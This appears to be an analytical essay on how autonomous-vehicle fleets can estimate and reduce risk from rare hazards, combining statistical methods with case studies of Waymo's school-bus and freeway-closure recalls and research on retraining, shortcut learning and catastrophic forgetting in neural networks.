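chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (all events so far)

Suppose a fleet logs 50 unusual encounters: 20 floods, 15 officers directing traffic, nine fires, two loose horses, a parade float, a burst hydrant, a fallen crane and a runaway shopping cart. Four types appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 4/50, or 8 percent. This works because any of the 50 encounters could have come last. An encounter picked at random would have been new to the fleet in that position only if its type appears nowhere else in the log, and the chance of that is 4 in 50.

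The rule would easily distinguish the two worlds. After ten million miles in world A, a fleet would have encountered nearly every type several times, and the estimate would be close to zero. In world B, about 999 of the 1,000 encounters would each be the only one of its type, so the estimate would be 99.9 percent, which is correct.

*STADS* (2018) applied this approach to software testing, treating a program's behaviors as species. To use it on cars, a company has to log every encounter with a hazard, including hazards its cars now handle well. If it logs only failures, repeat encounters disappear from the log once a fix works, and every new entry looks like the first of its kind.

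The rule also assumes that encounters are independent, but one storm can produce a hundred encounters with flooding in an afternoon. Those repeats add to the total without adding any hazard types seen only once, which makes the estimate too optimistic.

Another problem is that a developer who checks the estimate after every test and stops at the first low reading will tend to stop during a lucky streak. Li and colleagues remove this problem with an upper limit that holds at all times simultaneously, so the developer can check as often as they like. On records of AI coding agents, their method gave tighter limits than the standard rule corrected for repeated checks. It should suit driving software too, though a fleet would still have to deal with the storms.

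One sighting may not be enough for a fix, either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing idea to situations that a system has seen fewer than some chosen number of times. In world A, the fleet sees each type about ten times in ten million miles. If a network needed 20 examples to learn a type, more than 99 percent of the risk would remain after those miles, even though the fleet had seen every type. Artificial examples could supply the rest, if they are realistic enough.

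### Collecting types of scene

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, approach the count using the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random stickers someone must buy to complete an album. If all N types are equally common, the collector needs N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) stickers on average. Encountering every type of hazard at least once would therefore take an average of about 519 encounters, or five million miles, in World A and about 14 million encounters, or 144 billion miles, in World B.

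Real types of scene are not equally common, so Hauer and colleagues use simulation:

1. Sort recorded driving into types, such as "lane change" or "cut-in", and count how often each occurs.
2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, with a chosen share of all scenes, and scale the other shares down to make room.
3. Draw scenes at random until every type has turned up, including the imaginary one.
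4. Repeat this many times and find how many draws are enough in, say, 99 percent of the runs.

In one example, a company knows of 45 types and wants to check that it isn't missing another that makes up one scene in 10,000. It would need to collect 46,561 scenes to be 99 percent confident. For the same confidence about a type ten times rarer, it would need about 513,000.

The method gives engineers a principled way to decide when to stop collecting data, but it can only rule out missing types one at a time. In world B each type makes up a millionth of all encounters, so even an empty list would count as complete for types that make up at least one in 10,000 encounters. The Good-Turing rule is better for judging the remaining risk because it estimates the combined share of all unseen types. Hauer and colleagues invented three of their four sets of frequencies, and the fourth, based on real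 driving, had only six types.

### The count depends on the grouping

Both methods need someone to decide when two scenes are of the same type. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, show how much depends on that decision. They had a neural network sort three-second scenes from drone recordings of German highways into 64 categories, then 128, then 253. They then applied the coupon-collector method with an imaginary type that makes up one scene in 1,000.

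The method required 3,853 scenes with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128, and 35,773 with 253. The network's training set had 9,841 scenes, so it would count as complete with 64 categories but fall far short with 128. Using more categories made the scenes within each one more similar, but it didn't help predict whether a car would change lanes. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that there is still no reliable way to choose the number of categories. Their scenes also contain only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so the network couldn't form a category for an officer waving traffic through, however many categories it used.

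Experts can instead describe scenes with tags. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes ways to measure how well a collection of scenarios covers a car's operating conditions. But as Roßberg and colleagues point out, tags can't reveal a kind of scene that nobody thought to tag.

For safety, it is more useful to group scenes by the fix they need. Li and colleagues suggest that, for AI systems in general, a failure should count as new if the fixes already in place would not have dealt with it. The earlier example of an officer hidden by a bus or a cement truck is then one type of hazard for a car that remembers the officer's instruction, but two for a car whose engineers have to patch each version separately. The number of types therefore depends on the car as well as the road, and a car with better understanding would face fewer of them.

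### How many miles prove a car is safe

A company could measure the overall rate of harm instead of counting hazards. The simplest tool for this is the rule of three. If a harmful event happens with probability F in each mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 percent when n is about 3/F. So after n miles without a harmful event, the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n per mile.

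In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show how their death rate compared with that of human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. To show that the fleet's death rate was 20 percent lower, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the same 100 cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles by then, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

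Waymo has driven 271 million miles, close to the 275 million that seemed out of reach in 2016. But 275 million is enough only if the fleet has had no deaths. With one death the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two about 580 million. At an assumed five million miles a week, 11 billion miles would still take about 42 years.

A fleet much safer than human drivers would need fewer miles than that larger figure, because bigger differences are easier to detect. If its death rate were half that of human drivers, the formula gives 1.1 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates, from RAND and from Mobileye and Volvo, rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few deaths. The objection doesn't affect the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock calculated that comparing injury rates takes 161 million miles, against 11 billion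 for death rates, so Waymo's fleet has already driven enough to compare injuries.

Strictly speaking, each result applies only to the software that drove those miles, and Waymo keeps changing its software. We also can't infer the shape of the tail from a good overall rate. In world B, a fleet's record could show that it is safer than human drivers even if none of its fixes had made a difference. We would then have good reason to let the cars drive, but not to expect them to improve.

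### Concentrating tests on dangerous moments

Rarity slows learning as well as testing. In *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) use the phrase to mean that almost all driving data contain very little information about dangerous events. In their simplified model, much as in Mobileye's, ordinary scenes add only noise to the average that guides training. Under an assumption that holds best early in training, leaving out those scenes reduces the variance of the average by a factor of at least 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of dangerous events in the data. If that share is one in a million, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

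Liu and Feng warn against training only on crashes, because the network also needs near misses to learn which actions avoid a crash. Much of a crash recording may be uneventful driving, so picking out the moments that matter is itself hard.

Testing can use a similar shortcut. *From the Lab to the Street* (2017) describes how researchers at the University of Michigan make risky behavior more frequent in simulation and then correct the result mathematically. Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in one of every million ordinary encounters, and a simulator makes this happen in one of every 100, which is 10,000 times too often. If the software crashes five times in 10,000 simulated encounters, all after violent braking, each crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. The estimated rate is five crashes per 100 million ordinary encounters, and the simulator needs 10,000 runs to find it instead of 100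 million.

This gets difficult when many vehicles interact over a long drive, because the corrections can vary wildly. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Liu and colleagues addressed this by training the surrounding traffic to behave normally most of the time and make a dangerous move only at critical moments. They removed the uneventful moments from the training record and joined up the critical ones, so the network learned only from those. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks among virtual traffic of this kind. The method measured the car's crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have.

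Speeding up testing 1,000 times cuts the miles needed from 11 billion to 11 million, but only for dangers that the simulator contains. If it models cars that brake and cut in, it can test those thoroughly, but it won't produce a pickup being towed backwards at an angle. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe a related problem, the "pesticide paradox": software that engineers have debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. Faster testing gives a much better estimate of the risk from known hazards but doesn't reduce the number of unknown types.

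### New cities and new weather

An estimate of the unseen share is valid only for more driving of the same kind. Hauer and colleagues note that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Suppose a fleet has reduced its unseen share to 2 percent in its current cities, then expands to a snowy city where a fifth of the hazards are of types not found in the old ones. Its unseen share there starts at about 22 percent.

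Koopman lists local customs that a newcomer has to learn, including chairs that reserve a parking space and the "Pittsburgh Left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light goes green. Waymo similarly faced new hazards from freeways and floods. The fleet doesn't start from nothing, since the other 78 percent carries over in this example. But a company that keeps expanding keeps meeting new hazards, so its failure rate could stay level even while its engineers fix every failure they find. Koopman thinks an acceptable level of remaining risk is "easily a decade away", if companies can reach it at all, but this is an informed guess because the tail of rare hazards hasn't been measured.

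### Data that would measure the tail

Public crash reports and recalls can't supply the measurement because they leave out the encounters that went well. For each city and kind of road, a company would need to publish the miles driven and how many types of hazard its cars had met once, twice, three times and so on. Someone outside the company should define the types in advance, since the company could otherwise make rare types seem fewer by merging them. The company should also report how much harm each type could do, because one washed-out bridge matters more than a hundred harmless oddities. Waymo's labeling software already sorts the events that its Critic flags, so the company probably has much of this data.

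Plotting the number of hazard types met against miles driven would then show which world the cars are in. In world A the curve would flatten after about five million miles. In world B it would keep climbing by one new type every 10,000 miles, with no visible bend even after a billion miles. To measure how well each fix works beyond the scenes used to make it, the company could run its software from before and after the fix on related scenes that its engineers hadn't used, and publish how many the fix had corrected.

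## Did the fixes hold? Waymo's school-bus and freeway-closure recalls

Without tests of that kind, the best public evidence on how well fixes work comes from Waymo's recalls. For each recall, the company has to tell NHTSA what went wrong and what it changed. For the recalls involving school buses and closed freeway lanes, there is also a record of what the cars did afterwards.

### Eight recalls in three years

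Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted the freeway recall of June 2026 as Waymo's sixth. Two more followed in November.

| Year | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Two cars mispredicted the motion of a towed pickup and hit it | Interpretation |
| 2024 | Cars could hit poles and similar fixed objects | Detection or interpretation |
| 2025 | Cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Detection in some cases, perhaps interpretation in others |
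| 2025 | Cars stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove past it | Interpretation, then priority |
| 2026 | Cars on faster roads could slow for floodwater without stopping | Interpretation or priority |
| 2026 | Cars drove into freeway construction zones at speed | Interpretation, priority or both |
| 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | Probably the same |
| 2026 | A car moved off after losing sight of an officer who had told it to stop | Interpretation |

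The last column involves some judgment, because Waymo often describes the causes vaguely. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, Waymo attributes the collisions with gates and chains either to how the software detected them or to how it responded. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that the software sometimes missed thin objects, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) attributes the recall over poles to the cars' "detection response", which could mean detecting the poles or responding to them. Still, missed objects are a likely main cause of only these two recalls. In most of the others, the car detected what was there and then misjudged it or prioritized another goal.

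A recall can be filed after the cars have been fixed, because US law requires one for a safety defect even if the company has already repaired it. Waymo had finished sending out its fix for gates and chains by late December 2024, months before it filed the recall.

The three oldest fixes may well have held. Waymo hasn't filed a second recall for towed vehicles, poles or gates, although a failure can recur without leading to a recall. Problems with school buses and freeway closures did recur. One possible reason is that a gate is a solid object wherever it stands, so the car has to do little more than detect it. At a school bus or a closed lane, the car also has to apply a rule and determine when and where it holds. Eight recalls are too few to establish that pattern.

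### A new release and an old rule

A school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign while children get on or off, and every US state forbids drivers to pass it then. In a filing that NHTSA published in December 2025, Waymo explains why its cars passed stopped school buses.

The software had for some time included features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, among them public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo put it on much of the fleet in mid-September. After that, a meeting with a school bus could go like this:

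1. The car detects the bus and its signals, and slows down or stops.
2. The new prediction method leads the car to conclude that it may be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The older feature for priority vehicles makes the car move out of the way.
4. The car drives past the bus while the lights are still flashing.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta on September 22. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and waited at first. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop sign. If the car was moving to clear the way for the bus, the maneuver makes some sense, but the bus had stopped to let students off. The car would have made an interpretation error in judging that it was in the way, and a priority error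 in treating that as more important than waiting.

A change to the prediction software triggered the feature for priority vehicles in scenes where it had previously done little harm, though nobody had changed the feature itself. Waymo's checks before the release didn't catch the effect. Any fix that alters a widely used part of the software carries this risk. Waymo may have improved its predictions in a great many scenes while making them worse in this one.

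How much Waymo's mileage can prove depends partly on when the fault appeared. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks whether it was old or new. Waymo should have found an old fault before other people did, while a new one would mean that the earlier safe miles were driven with different software. Waymo says the fault was new and arrived in September 2025. If so, it could not have shown up in the more than 100 million miles its cars had driven by July.

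But the August release can't have caused all the violations. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six violations since May of that year, so the count apparently begins before the release. Waymo's engineers also found the fault while looking into "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some cars were already doing it. There was probably at least one other cause, which fixing the priority feature would not remove.

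### The November update

Waymo's own monitoring picked up a car that, on September 22, slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The company later identified this as the first known case of the fault. In October its engineers found the cause and wrote an update. A safety committee decided on October 30 to release it ahead of the usual schedule, and all the affected cars had it by November 17. The fault was on the road for about nine weeks, or some 18 million miles at the two million miles a week that NHTSA gives for the fleet at the time.

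After the update, a car was supposed to remain stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop sign out, even if the car's software calculated that it was in someone's way. The filing doesn't specify the update's other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the original fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions.

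Most of the evidence on whether the update worked comes from Austin, where cameras on school buses record vehicles that pass them. By late November, the school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five of them came after November 5, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence that the update failed, because Waymo was still rolling it out and the cars may not have had it yet.

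A violation on December 1 is harder to dismiss, because every car had the update by then. The district told Reuters that the changes "did not resolve the issue", according to a copy of the story in the AI Incident Database.

In the meantime, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, had emailed Waymo on November 24 to ask whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided on a recall. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the updates had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, 2025, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*).

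The district had also asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when children travel to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) also reported this request, which the district said Waymo refused. Agreeing would have meant suspending service in Austin for more than eight hours each school day. Koopman suggests less disruptive measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the district's bus-tracking data to avoid the buses. Either would have protected children while Waymo found out whether its fix worked.

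Wired reported in March 2026 that Austin's school district helped Waymo with the repair by providing at least seven buses for a day of data collection. The school-bus violations continued. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, which summarizes a story in The Verge, reports at least 24 in Austin, including at least four since the update. In one, on January 19, a car passed a bus while children were waiting to cross the street.

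### The wrong answer from Michigan

One of the January violations had little in common with the fault Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop signs extended.

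1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

The car stopped correctly, but its software was uncertain whether the bus's signals were on. Nothing in this account suggests that the software judged the car to be blocking the bus. The November update could make a car wait for active signals, but only if the car detected them. So the repaired part may have worked properly that morning, even though the violation looked much the same from the street.

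The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the car's software was uncertain or why the agent got it wrong. The software may have had difficulty because flashing lights are dark part of the time, so it has to combine several camera images to tell that they are on. The agent should have been able to see the stop signs, since Waymo says its remote staff have live video and can rewind it.

People who favor a safe fallback want a car to stop and ask for help in an unfamiliar scene. Here the fallback failed because a person made a simple mistake. Human drivers on the street also did badly, as five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had people at the wheel.

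Waymo could reduce this risk without improving the car's perception. A wrong "no" from the agent could have led to a child's death, while a wrong "yes" would only have made the car wait briefly. It would therefore make sense to require a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that might be a loading school bus. A month earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what criteria its cars and remote staff use to decide whether a car may proceed past a stopped bus.

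### Counting violations without counting buses

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall's remedy worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date.

That is more than the public reports suggest. According to the totals from Austin and Atlanta, most known violations happened before Waymo finished the update. NHTSA probably has many unpublished reports, perhaps from Waymo itself. If so, the November update did much less than the company claimed at the time.

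Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In the fall of 2025, it received 12 citations for the original fault in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. April to early November 2026 included roughly 20 weeks of school. By the rule of three, 20 weeks without a citation put the rate below 3/20, or 0.15 a week, with 95 percent confidence. That is a drop of more than 90 percent, even though the fleet has grown.

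However, a car can illegally pass a school bus without getting a citation. Koopman points out that Austin's buses have cameras, while the reports from Atlanta depend on somebody witnessing the violation. A city with few cameras could have many violations and no citations.

The first update seems to have helped somewhat, judging by Austin's numbers. The district counted 19 violations in about 13 weeks of school. In the roughly six school weeks between the end of the rollout and January 19, there were at least four, compared with about nine expected at the earlier rate. Most likely, the November update removed one cause, other causes kept producing violations through the winter, and later changes dealt with many of those. Fixing failures as they were found seems to have worked here, but it took most of a school year.

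It is harder to tell whether the cars handle stopped school buses better than human drivers do. Peña said that they do, but Koopman roughly calculated that they were perhaps ten times worse. Checking either claim requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars have encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 for the number each vehicle had encountered, but no count is public. The closest public figure is Peña's "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", quoted in Education Week (2026).

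Austin officials have also compared Waymo's software with drivers who get a ticket for passing a school bus in the city, 98 percent of whom don't get another. By that comparison, people seem to learn from one ticket and the software does not. But this treats a whole fleet as one driver. Suppose a person meets a stopped school bus 20 times a year and wrongly passes one in 5,000. After a ticket, their chance of another violation within a year is 0.4 percent, even if the ticket doesn't change how they drive. A fleet that is exactly as careful but meets 3,000 stopped buses a week will commit about 30 violations a year.

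The same weakness affects Koopman's remark that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their license. But the critics are right to expect more from a fleet than from individual human drivers, because a successful update should soon make violations rare everywhere.

Waymo also stresses that none of these events led to a collision, and that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing the buses. Both points are relevant, but Austin and Atlanta had reported only about 30 violations between them by early 2026. Thirty violations without a collision show, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than one in ten ends in a collision, and a risk even close to that would be unacceptable around children.

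School buses are a comparatively easy test of fixing failures one by one, because the cars encounter so many of them that engineers soon find out whether a fix has worked. But if a fault caused only one violation a month, Waymo would need 30 months without a violation to show that a fix had cut the rate tenfold.

### Closed ramps and coned-off lanes

Waymo first let its driverless cars onto freeways in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, according to CBS News. NHTSA had written to the company in 2024 about cars that drove into construction zones, among other things. Driving into a construction zone on a freeway puts road workers in the path of much faster cars.

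The first freeway incidents in Waymo's filing, which NHTSA published in amended form in July 2026, took place in Phoenix. One car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone on April 11, and five did so on April 19. The road authorities had planned these closures. Waymo limited its freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them.

On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. CBS News spoke to Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car drove through a construction zone that month with police chasing it. Slade remembered signs and flashing lights ahead of the car, "and it sped up."

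Waymo wrote that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognize the construction zone. The wrong priorities could lead a car into a closed lane because that lane is often the emptiest one on the freeway, and a planner designed to keep the car away from other vehicles may rate it as the safest.

Waymo took its cars off the freeways again, reported a recall of 3,871 vehicles to NHTSA on June 12 and had new software on all of them by June 29. The remedy drew on every approach to rare hazards at once:

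- The software became better at recognizing freeway construction zones, and at responding to emergency vehicles in them.
- It gave construction zones more weight relative to other hazards.
- A car that suspected it was in a construction zone would slow down.
- Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures and keeps cars out of them.
- Remote staff could do more to help a car that had entered one.

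The freeway-closure repair was much broader than the school-bus update. It covered both possible causes and added a safe response in case the car still made a mistake.

Sources differ on when the cars returned to the freeways. Waymo's filing gives June 25. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* says July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says July 29, beginning in Phoenix. Perhaps Waymo started with limited driving in June and took passengers a month later.

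Waymo's cars began entering freeway closures again in the fall. Rivers, citing the filing for recall 26E086, reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Three more followed on November 9, after Waymo had tightened its limits on freeway driving. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates one of the events to November 5, when three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame.

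The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past a highway patrol rolling roadblock. Officers were holding traffic back while debris was cleared from the road. Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block the car with their cruisers, and that the patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Rules the department had adopted in April allowed it to restrict freeway driving alone. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other cities. On November 19, it filed the recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy, and keeping the cars off freeways was the only protection in place.

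### How much the freeway record proves

By raw counts, the June remedy achieved little. Waymo recorded 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The number of vehicles it recalled grew by only 16 percent between June and November, too little to change that conclusion.

The counts are a rough guide, though. Five entries in April fell on one day, and so did all seven in May. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so seven entries may reflect a single mistake. It isn't clear whether the three cars near Burlingame count as one incident or three. Waymo also hasn't published how many closures its cars handled correctly. Freeway service reached Miami in May and Austin in September, so the cars may have met far more closures in the fall than in the spring.

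The cars went 14 weeks before the first incident in the November count if they were back on freeways from June 25, or nine weeks if they returned on July 29. Either way, the remedy may have worked for a while. The failures could have come back because of new cities, a different style of closure, or a side effect of a later software release, as happened with school buses. Bad luck could also be the cause, since a few closures can produce many entries.

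Waymo emphasizes that there were no collisions or injuries and called the November events "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The Straits Times reported that the company also says the closed-lane recall concerns unusual circumstances. Waymo's general record supports some patience, as the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that its crash rate per million miles is falling.

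California's regulator sees a repeated failure, and told CBS News that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions after May. The sequence supports this view, since Waymo's April measures didn't prevent the May entries, the June remedy didn't prevent those in the fall, and the tighter November limits didn't prevent the last three.

Calling the incidents isolated does little to show that Waymo's fixes generalize. If the closures in the fall closely resembled those in May, the remedy failed on the hazard it was meant for. If they differed too much for the remedy to apply, each fix covers only a narrow group of closures, and road crews can arrange cones in many ways. The best case for Waymo is that the remedy made its cars much less likely to enter any given closure, but the number of closures they encountered rose faster than that likelihood fell. That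 could be true, and the company could show it by publishing how many closures its cars encountered before and after June.

To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to give the state evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. By the rule of three, those cars would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. The closures would also have to be as varied as those the fleet will encounter.

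## Does retraining on failures teach a network the general lesson?

Even if Waymo's test cars passed 3,000 freeway closures without a mistake, we wouldn't know whether their network had learned that a row of cones closes a lane or only what closures in a few cities look like. We can't tell from recall filings either, because Waymo often changes several parts of the software at once and describes each change in a sentence or two. In a controlled experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time and choose the test scenes in advance.

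### What retraining changes

Suppose a car drove into a coned-off lane at night, and engineers retrain its network on recordings of that failure. The training program repeats four steps:

1. The network processes a scene and gives an answer, say a 50 percent chance that the lane is closed.
2. A loss function measures how far this is from the correct answer, 100 percent.
3. The program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss.
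4. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

In a very simple network that just adds up the cues in a scene, step 4 follows this rule:

change in wᵢ = η(y − p)xᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight on cue i, xᵢ is the strength of that cue, p is the network's answer, y is the correct answer and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the scene has two cues, cones and darkness, each with strength 1. If p = 0.5, y = 1 and η = 1, both weights rise by 0.5 because both cues were present when the answer was wrong. The network therefore becomes more likely to brake for open lanes at night. Training on examples of open lanes in the dark would lower the weight on darkness again.

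Researchers call a rule like "dark means closed" a shortcut, because it works on the training examples for the wrong reason. Retraining can also cause forgetting, because a large network uses the same weights in many kinds of scene. A change that helps with cones may also alter the network's response to a school bus, and retraining won't correct any resulting errors if the new data contain no school buses.

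### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Engineers can weaken a known shortcut by training on examples that contradict it. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* how this can backfire when there are two shortcuts. Their network had to tell "city" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. They pasted pictures of the cars onto city or country backgrounds and added a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background matched the type of car 95 percent of the time, and so did the object.

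After ordinary training, the network got 97.6 percent of such images right. Its accuracy dropped by about 15 points when only the background was misleading, 11 points when only the object was, and 69 points when both were. A training method that gives extra weight to images with a misleading background reduced the background drop from 15 points to 4 but increased the object drop from 11 to 27. Correcting for the object instead nearly eliminated the object drop but doubled the 15-point background drop.

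Correcting for both shortcuts at once reduced both losses. The researchers' own method trains a separate final layer for each shortcut and kept all three losses below 6 points, but someone first has to know what the shortcuts are.

How shortcuts interact was still an open question in *MiMu* (2025), a later attempt to reduce several at once. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, answers it for simple networks, in which the cues effectively vote. To apply this to a closed lane, suppose that the cones have a strength of 2, a flashing arrow board 4 and workers in vests 3. A cue that is absent votes the other way, and the network treats the lane as closed if the total is above zero. The lane is closed in all four of these scenes:

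| Scene | Before retraining | After it learns to ignore workers | After it also ignores the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones, arrow and workers | +9 | +6 | +2 |
| Cones and arrow | +3 | +6 | +2 |
| Cones and workers | +1 | −2 | +2 |
| Cones only | −5 | −2 | +2 |

The first correction makes the network fail in a scene that it used to get right, because the workers had outweighed the missing arrow. The worst total still improves, from −5 to −2. Alavi proves that in the simple model, correcting more shortcuts never makes the worst case worse, but it can make the network do worse on particular kinds of scene.

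Alavi found the same pattern in deep networks. In one test with eight artificial shortcuts, correcting four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading. So the network didn't learn to ignore irrelevant cues in general. Both studies show that a correct fix can cause a new failure, but they used images with unusually strong shortcuts, so we can't infer from them how often this happens on the road.

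### What networks forget

When engineers train an object detector in stages, it often gets worse at what it learned first. *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (2025) traced this decline to one part of the network. The detector still found and boxed objects nearly as well as before, but it became much worse at labeling them. A car with this problem might still detect a police officer but label the officer incorrectly.

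Many of these experiments add new object categories at each stage. For a car, the categories may stay the same while the scenes change. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) says fewer researchers have studied this separate problem.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, come closer to what a driverless-car company does. They took two planning networks that could already drive in simulation, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, and retrained them on seven groups of recorded scenes, one group after another. The planners received lists of objects instead of camera images, so perception errors played no part. Each version then drove through 56 simulated scenes of 20 seconds. The table gives the scores from the main runs, where 1 is best:

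| | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| After retraining all weights | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| After training only small added layers | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| The same, with earlier examples mixed in | 0.45 | 0.83 |

In the 24 main experiments, which also varied the order of the groups and the random seed, no final version was measurably better than the original. Much of the damage to Diffusion Planner came from one group, labeled "stationary". Training only the added layers on this group increased the average error in the planned path by about 8 meters or more in the other six groups. Training on another group afterwards largely reversed this increase, so the final score depended heavily on the order.

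These results are a serious warning about quick updates, but weaker evidence about a company's full retraining. The networks were small by industry standards, the groups consisted of recorded traffic instead of collected failures, and the training recipe may have contributed to the collapse. Training on all seven groups together avoided much of the loss, though it still didn't beat the original planners.

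Training a network to drive may also remove some of the general knowledge that made it useful for rare hazards. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, tested vision-language models on 1,000 rare road scenes. They scored each model on how many of the important objects it mentioned, before and after other teams had trained it on driving data. The driving versions kept only 30 to 74 percent of the original models' scores, and those trained on more varied data generally kept more. Part of the drop may reflect shorter answers, since a model can recognize an object without mentioning it.

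### How many examples a rare concept needs

Retraining also requires enough examples. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 34 models that connect images and text. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data and compared the counts with how well the models recognized or drew each concept. For recognition, the result was roughly:

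accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(number of examples)

If b, the gain from each tenfold increase in examples, were ten points, going from 100 examples to 1,000 would add ten points, and the next ten points would take another 9,000 examples. The pattern held when the researchers removed the training images most similar to the test images, and when they used only artificial data. They also tested 40 models on 290 of the rarest concepts. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on a standard test, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

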